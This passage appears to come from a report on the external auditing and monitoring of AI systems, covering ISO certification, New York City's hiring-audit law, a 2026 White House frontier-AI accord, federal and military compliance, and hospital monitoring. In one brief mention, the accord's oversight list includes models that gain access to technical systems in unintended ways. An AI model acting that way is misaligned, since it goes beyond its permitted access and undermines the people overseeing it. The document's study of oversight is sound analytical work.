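ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier examines documents and interviews staff, then issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

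The certificate is evidence that these processes existed and that staff followed them in the cases the certifier sampled. It does not show that any product is accurate. The standard sets no minimum sensitivity, so a developer could set a sensitivity target of 60%, record its reasons, meet the target and still qualify. The certificate also covers only a stated scope, which may be one office or product line. A hospital should read the scope and ask for test results before relying on a certificate. Certification does not replace the assessment that the AI Act requires before sale.

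ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including their auditors' competence and how to calculate the time an audit needs. It builds on general rules that prevent a certifier from certifying a management system it has advised on in the previous two years. National accreditation bodies can check that certifiers follow the rules. This makes a certificate more credible than a report by an unaccredited firm, but the client still pays the certifier and can usually move to a competitor.

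### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when a law requires outside audits of algorithms. It covers hiring and promotion software, which is not safety-critical, but it is still useful evidence because many proposals for safety audits rely on the same mechanism. An organisation hires an auditor, publishes the findings and is expected to fix any problems under public pressure.

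An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't be employed by the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer may pay for the audit.

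The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates from each sex and ethnic group, and from combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool chooses people who can do the job.

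In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that the tool is exempt. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with bad audit results also has a reason not to publish them, since a rejected candidate could use them in court.

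New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

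The law would have been easier to enforce with a public register of all such tools, including those that employers consider exempt, because inspectors would have known where to look. The AI Act partly does this by requiring developers to register any Annex III system they claim is not high-risk. The city could also have inspected employers without waiting for complaints, since candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. Patients are similarly unlikely to complain about a hospital alert that never went off.

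### The White House accord

In the United States, independent assessment of the most powerful general-purpose models depends on a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves open the possibility of later laws.

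Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signed text, which sets out four layers of oversight. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that makes sure the controls work. It must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees how any problems are fixed.

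Under that wording, the auditor's task is to examine the controls, which is narrower than judging whether the model is safe. A control can work as intended and still be designed to detect the wrong thing. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. A hospital whose software uses one of these models could not learn from such an assessment whether the software's medical advice is correct.

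In December the companies agreed to a timetable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee could therefore meet before it has an auditor's report. The auditors will also start work before the companies' internal standards are due.

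Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited firms would bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals.

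The gap both firms describe is real, whatever their motives. But accreditation could exclude university researchers and small technical groups, who may be better at finding dangerous behaviour than a firm whose experience is in checking controls. It would be safer to require that all reviewers make disclosures and be free to report, and to require accreditation only for work that resembles certification.

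Reactions from outside the audit industry are mixed. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but sees open questions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a non-binding discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, contains a section on audits by "independent verification organizations".

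### Auditors paid by the organisations they audit

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 plants in an experiment published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

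For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI system, where an auditor can soften a conclusion without falsifying a number, which random repeat checks would catch less often.

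Hospitals could copy much of the arrangement. Several hospital groups could pay into a fund that assigns reviewers, sets the fee in advance and has a second reviewer repeat one audit in ten. If a hospital has to hire its own reviewer, its board should appoint the reviewer for a fixed term of several years and bar the reviewer's firm from selling the hospital other services. The contract should let the reviewer report a danger to the authorities without the hospital's consent.

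### Expertise, secrets and false reassurance

**Few people can do the work.** A good review of the hospital alert needs someone who understands statistics, someone who knows how wards work and someone experienced in examining records. Small hospitals are unlikely to employ all of them. Hospitals that use the same product and have similar patients could share reviewers, such as the clinicians who review patient records. They could also divide the work so that scarce experts do only what others can't. Software can do some of the checks, but someone has to validate it first, as with automated graders.

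Developers have a fair claim to keep code and model weights as trade secrets, but many important tests require neither. A hospital can measure sensitivity from the model's scores and its own patients' outcomes. If a reviewer needs to see the model's internals, she can work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement doesn't cover safety findings. Hospitals should refuse to sign a purchase contract that forbids them from publishing test results, because it protects the developer's reputation more than its secrets.

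**A favourable report may reassure people too much.** Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement. The summary that most people read should state the limits, for example: "We tested version 4 on adult surgical wards in March. We did not test it on dialysis patients or check how staff respond at night." It should also give an expiry date and list the changes that would make the report invalid sooner. Desai reports that two American organisations now combine an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That schedule would suit products that change often, provided the tests cover the task the customer cares about.

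### Matching the reviewer to the risk

Full independence for every check would be slow and expensive, and outsiders would spend much of their time learning what local staff already know. The fictional hospital group could reserve it for the occasions when a mistaken approval would do the most harm:

| Occasion | Reviewer | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly monitoring results | Quality staff from outside the project | Technical |
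| First use, or restart after a suspension | A reviewer who reports directly to the board | Technical and managerial |
| Yearly bias audit and repeat of the main tests | An outside team with a fixed fee | Technical and managerial, and financial as far as possible |
| A death that may involve the alert | An official investigator, or a team from another hospital group | All three |

The hospital should have to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, whoever does the review, and the reviewer should check the fix. If the medical director rejects a finding, her reasons should go to the board with the reviewer's original report, so that she can't settle the disagreement by editing the summary.

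## Do organisations carry out these requirements?

Most evidence on compliance comes from organisations describing their own work, and outsiders have rarely checked these accounts. Checking can change the findings considerably. In New York City, state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches of the hiring-software law among companies where the city had found one.

### US civilian agencies

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI, or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the replies with the agencies' public lists of AI uses, but did not examine the systems themselves (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

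| Agency | What it told the reporters or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in every compliance field for 90 high-impact uses, and took four others out of use |
| Labor | Said it had all the practices in place, and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
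| State | Retired one high-impact use, and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop any use, but did not sort its uses by risk |
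| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply or publish an updated list |

Veterans Affairs has the most relevant systems, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Its withdrawal of four systems suggests that the deadline had some effect. But a completed field shows only that the department reported doing a test, not whether the test was any good. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, had published no update, and the FAA began using SMART five months later.

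An agency may have good reason to reclassify a use. The Department of Energy's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency's was a system for managing records. None of these sounds safety-critical. But the agency that chooses the classification would also have to do the extra work, so someone outside the agency should check its choice.

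Agencies seldom used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's rules. They had about two years to prepare, so lack of time is a poor excuse.

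### The US military

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the Department of Defense applies "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, and asked each about one AI use. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that these uses included weapons for recognising targets.

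EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

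Officials answered these questions about their own systems in the summer of 2025. A plan to monitor is weaker evidence than a year of monitoring records, so even the seven positive answers are little help in predicting what will happen in the field.

The ten selected cases establish that the gaps exist in systems that the department's offices chose or agreed to discuss with auditors, but they do not show how common the gaps are. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO warned against applying the results to the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn its ten cases at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 12% and 74%.

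The evidence on staffing is firmer because it covers the whole office in charge of Responsible AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that gap that collaboration would have helped solve. Under a strategy issued in January 2026, the department also has to adopt AI faster. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

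### Hospitals

The best figures on hospitals come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias.

The federal office for health information technology published higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% reported evaluating it for bias, and 79% reported evaluating it after it went into use. The two analyses may have counted answers differently, so hospitals may have improved less than the figures suggest.

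Nobody checked the hospitals' answers in either year, and hospitals that answered "yes" may have done very different amounts of work. A hospital that compared sensitivity between groups using 15 cases from the smaller group could truthfully say it had evaluated the model for bias. As the fictional hospital's audit showed, it would need about 170 cases to have a good chance of confirming even a ten-point gap.

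Published accounts of deployments are more discouraging. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that such monitoring was "entirely absent" goes further than the evidence, because researchers often write up a project soon after launch and may not describe the routine work that follows. Even so, other hospitals can't learn from these studies how to organise continuing oversight.

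### Devices on the market

Recalls provide evidence that doesn't depend on a survey. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls among 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The recalls involved 60 of the devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of these early faults were presumably present at launch, so a hospital should check a new product most closely in its first months.

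A recall often means correcting the software rather than removing the product. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, so the 94% of devices without one may still have faults.

Hospitals can't rely much on published trials of AI devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study. Three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search may have missed studies that don't name the product clearly, and software that only measures the size of an organ may not need a trial of survival. Even so, a hospital buying one of the other devices will usually have to find out for itself whether patients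 benefit.

### Why monitoring is difficult

The fullest account of the obstacles comes from the three workshops that NIST held in 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI consortium. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' statements, together with extracts from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it would cover for the hospital alert |
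|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether sensitivity is still 80% |
| Operations | Whether scores reach every ward on time |
| Human factors | Whether nurses understand the alerts and act on them |
| Security | Whether an intruder could change the scores |
| Compliance | Whether the hospital keeps the logs the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether patients across the region are better off |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the extracts from the literature, and the reverse was true of security. Someone writing a monitoring plan from published papers could therefore neglect what practitioners find hardest. The participants do not represent all organisations that use AI, and Rao and colleagues focused mainly on generative systems. Their study identifies obstacles but cannot establish how common each one is.

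They describe five obstacles that affect every category. One is a shortage of trusted **methods**. Organisations lack common standards, the right measure depends on the use, and the correct answers needed to check outputs are often late or missing. Monitoring can also expose private data. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline on the subject, with little advice on which measures or statistics to use. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations.

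Limited **visibility** is harder to fix, because each organisation holds information that another needs. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and customers may not know what data it was trained on. An Air Force office told GAO that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Buyers could require this information in their contracts, but they are slow to learn from one another. Officials at four federal agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on data rights or testing.

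Rapid change adds to the work. Workshop participants described suppliers releasing new features faster than customers could check them, and teams adding users faster than they could add human reviewers. By the time a hospital finishes a yearly audit, it may no longer be using the version it audited.

**Incentives** often favour doing less. One participant said customers have no reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already want it. Organisations that report incidents may also reveal trade secrets or face lawsuits, risks that silent competitors avoid. Rules can also cause delays. Another participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

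The remaining obstacle is a lack of resources. Monitoring requires money, computing power and people who understand both AI and the work it supports. Participants warned that an organisation with too few experts may not know what it is failing to monitor. Veterans Affairs reported more completed checks than any other agency FedScoop covered, but it had earlier told GAO that it struggled to comply with federal policy, find enough money and technical resources, and hire AI staff.

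### Duties that fall between organisations

Workshop participants disagreed about who should monitor a system, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", meaning that nobody has clearly assigned the practical duties of checking and correcting a system, or that those who have the duties don't carry them out. Laws may still apply in such cases. Agyei's examples include the Epic sepsis model and the program that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care.

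Suppose the fictional hospital's developer receives every score the alert produces but no patient outcomes. The hospital has the outcomes but assumes that the developer is monitoring performance. When a new laboratory analyser lowers the alert's sensitivity, the developer sees a slight change in the scores but cannot tell that it matters. The hospital sees more emergencies and attributes them to a bad winter. Neither has calculated sensitivity, although together they have all the data needed to find the fault.

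A purchase contract can prevent this by giving each task to one organisation, along with the data it needs:

| Task | Who should do it | What the other must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Measure sensitivity at the hospital | Hospital | The developer supplies scores and version numbers |
| Compare results between hospitals | Developer, or a body the hospitals share | Each hospital supplies counts of outcomes |
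| Test a new version | Developer first, then hospital | The developer gives notice and shares its results |
| Warn other customers about a fault | Developer | The hospital reports the fault promptly |

Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that a telehealth association, like the healthcare providers, wants the FDA to hold developers accountable for generative products. Such accountability could strengthen a hospital's position when it negotiates such a contract, but it would not give the developer the outcomes, so the hospital would still have work to do.

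The same gap can occur inside a hospital. For example, a nurse might report a strange score to the technology department, which finds that the software is running normally and closes the case. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends giving every tool a named owner who follows up concerns, and making sure clinicians know who that is.

### Why small organisations struggle

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those in a larger health system, were more likely to check their models locally. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. According to federal figures, 37% of them used it in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system.

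Extra money could pay for a statistician, but a small hospital would still have too few cases to detect a fall in sensitivity reliably. Suppose it has 20 deteriorating patients a month, even fewer than the 5% group in the bias audit. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, its monthly control chart would raise an alarm only about one month in twenty.

Utilities face a more extreme version of this. Many of the roughly 2,000 community-owned electricity utilities in the United States serve small towns, and few can employ an AI specialist. If a utility uses a tool that recommends how to prevent overloads, dangerous situations may arise only once in several years, so it can't estimate the tool's success rate in them from local records. It has to test the tool on simulated emergencies or rely on results from other utilities. Simulations can include many more emergencies, but they may leave out unusual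 features of the local grid.

### The objection that these duties cost too much

Critics argue that such duties delay useful tools and favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more products. The available estimates partly support them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the price. The Commission expected users to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

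A study prepared for the Commission gave a much higher figure for a developer with no quality management system. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. A company with 20 products could spread the initial cost, paying €10,000 to €17,000 for each, but a company with a single product would bear all of it. Medical device companies already need a quality system, so the extra cost should fall mostly on newcomers to regulated work. All these figures are forecasts made before the law existed, and actual costs may differ.

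At Stanford, Jonathan Lu and colleagues audited two models that help clinicians decide when to discuss end-of-life care. They reported in 2022 that checking reliability and fairness took 115 hours of work, spread over eight to ten months. A large hospital can easily spare 115 hours, so the long wait may be the greater burden.

Delay can do more harm than the expense. Suppose the fictional hospital is considering an alert that has an 80% chance of preventing 200 deteriorations a month. There is also a 20% chance that it would cause 100 a month by sending nurses to the wrong patients, and that nobody would notice for three years. A test that reliably identifies the harmful kind prevents, on average, 0.2 × 100 × 36 = 720 deteriorations. The average cost of waiting depends on how long the test takes:

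| Length of test | Deteriorations the delay fails to prevent | Is the test worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 160 | Yes |
| 3 months | 480 | Yes |
| 6 months | 960 | No |

The objection is therefore strongest against slow approvals and paperwork that would not reveal a harmful system. It is weak against a short silent run, and against monitoring after launch, which doesn't delay anything.

One response is to **scale duties to risk**. The telehealth association asked the FDA to assess risk on two axes and to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try products under supervision. Article 17 of the AI Act already adjusts the quality system to the developer's size, but does not allow a lower level of protection. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for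 models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These rules would be lighter than those for commercial devices.

Scaling the requirements makes sense when it is based on the harm a mistake could do. Gottlieb's proposal would mostly help large teaching hospitals, which are already the best able to check their models. A missed alert is as dangerous to a patient in a small hospital as in a large one, so small hospitals need cheaper ways to meet the same standard.

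**Sharing the monitoring** deals better with the shortage of cases. If 25 small hospitals, each with 20 deteriorating patients a month, use the same alert and pool their counts, they have 500 cases a month, as many as the fictional group has on its own. A fall from 80% to 70% at all of them would then raise an alarm within a month about 99% of the time.

Pooling can still hide a failure at one site. If a broken data feed cut sensitivity to 40% at a single hospital, the pooled figure would fall only to 78.4%, well within its normal range. That hospital's own chart is nearly useless for detecting small losses, but it would have about an 87% chance of raising an alarm that month. Small hospitals should therefore keep simple local charts to detect large faults and use the pooled results to detect gradual declines.

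The United States has begun to build a shared system of this kind. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of hospitals will take part and that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data, then publish dashboards and evaluations. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI had already opened its reporting network to AI errors in August. The new project could add to the incidents people notice and report there by finding declines in performance that no single hospital would see.

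ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results soon. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, gave no value or timetable for the contract and named no hospitals when he described it in November. Hospitals that volunteer will probably have better records and more staff than those that don't, so ECRI's results will apply to small and independent hospitals only if it recruits some of them.
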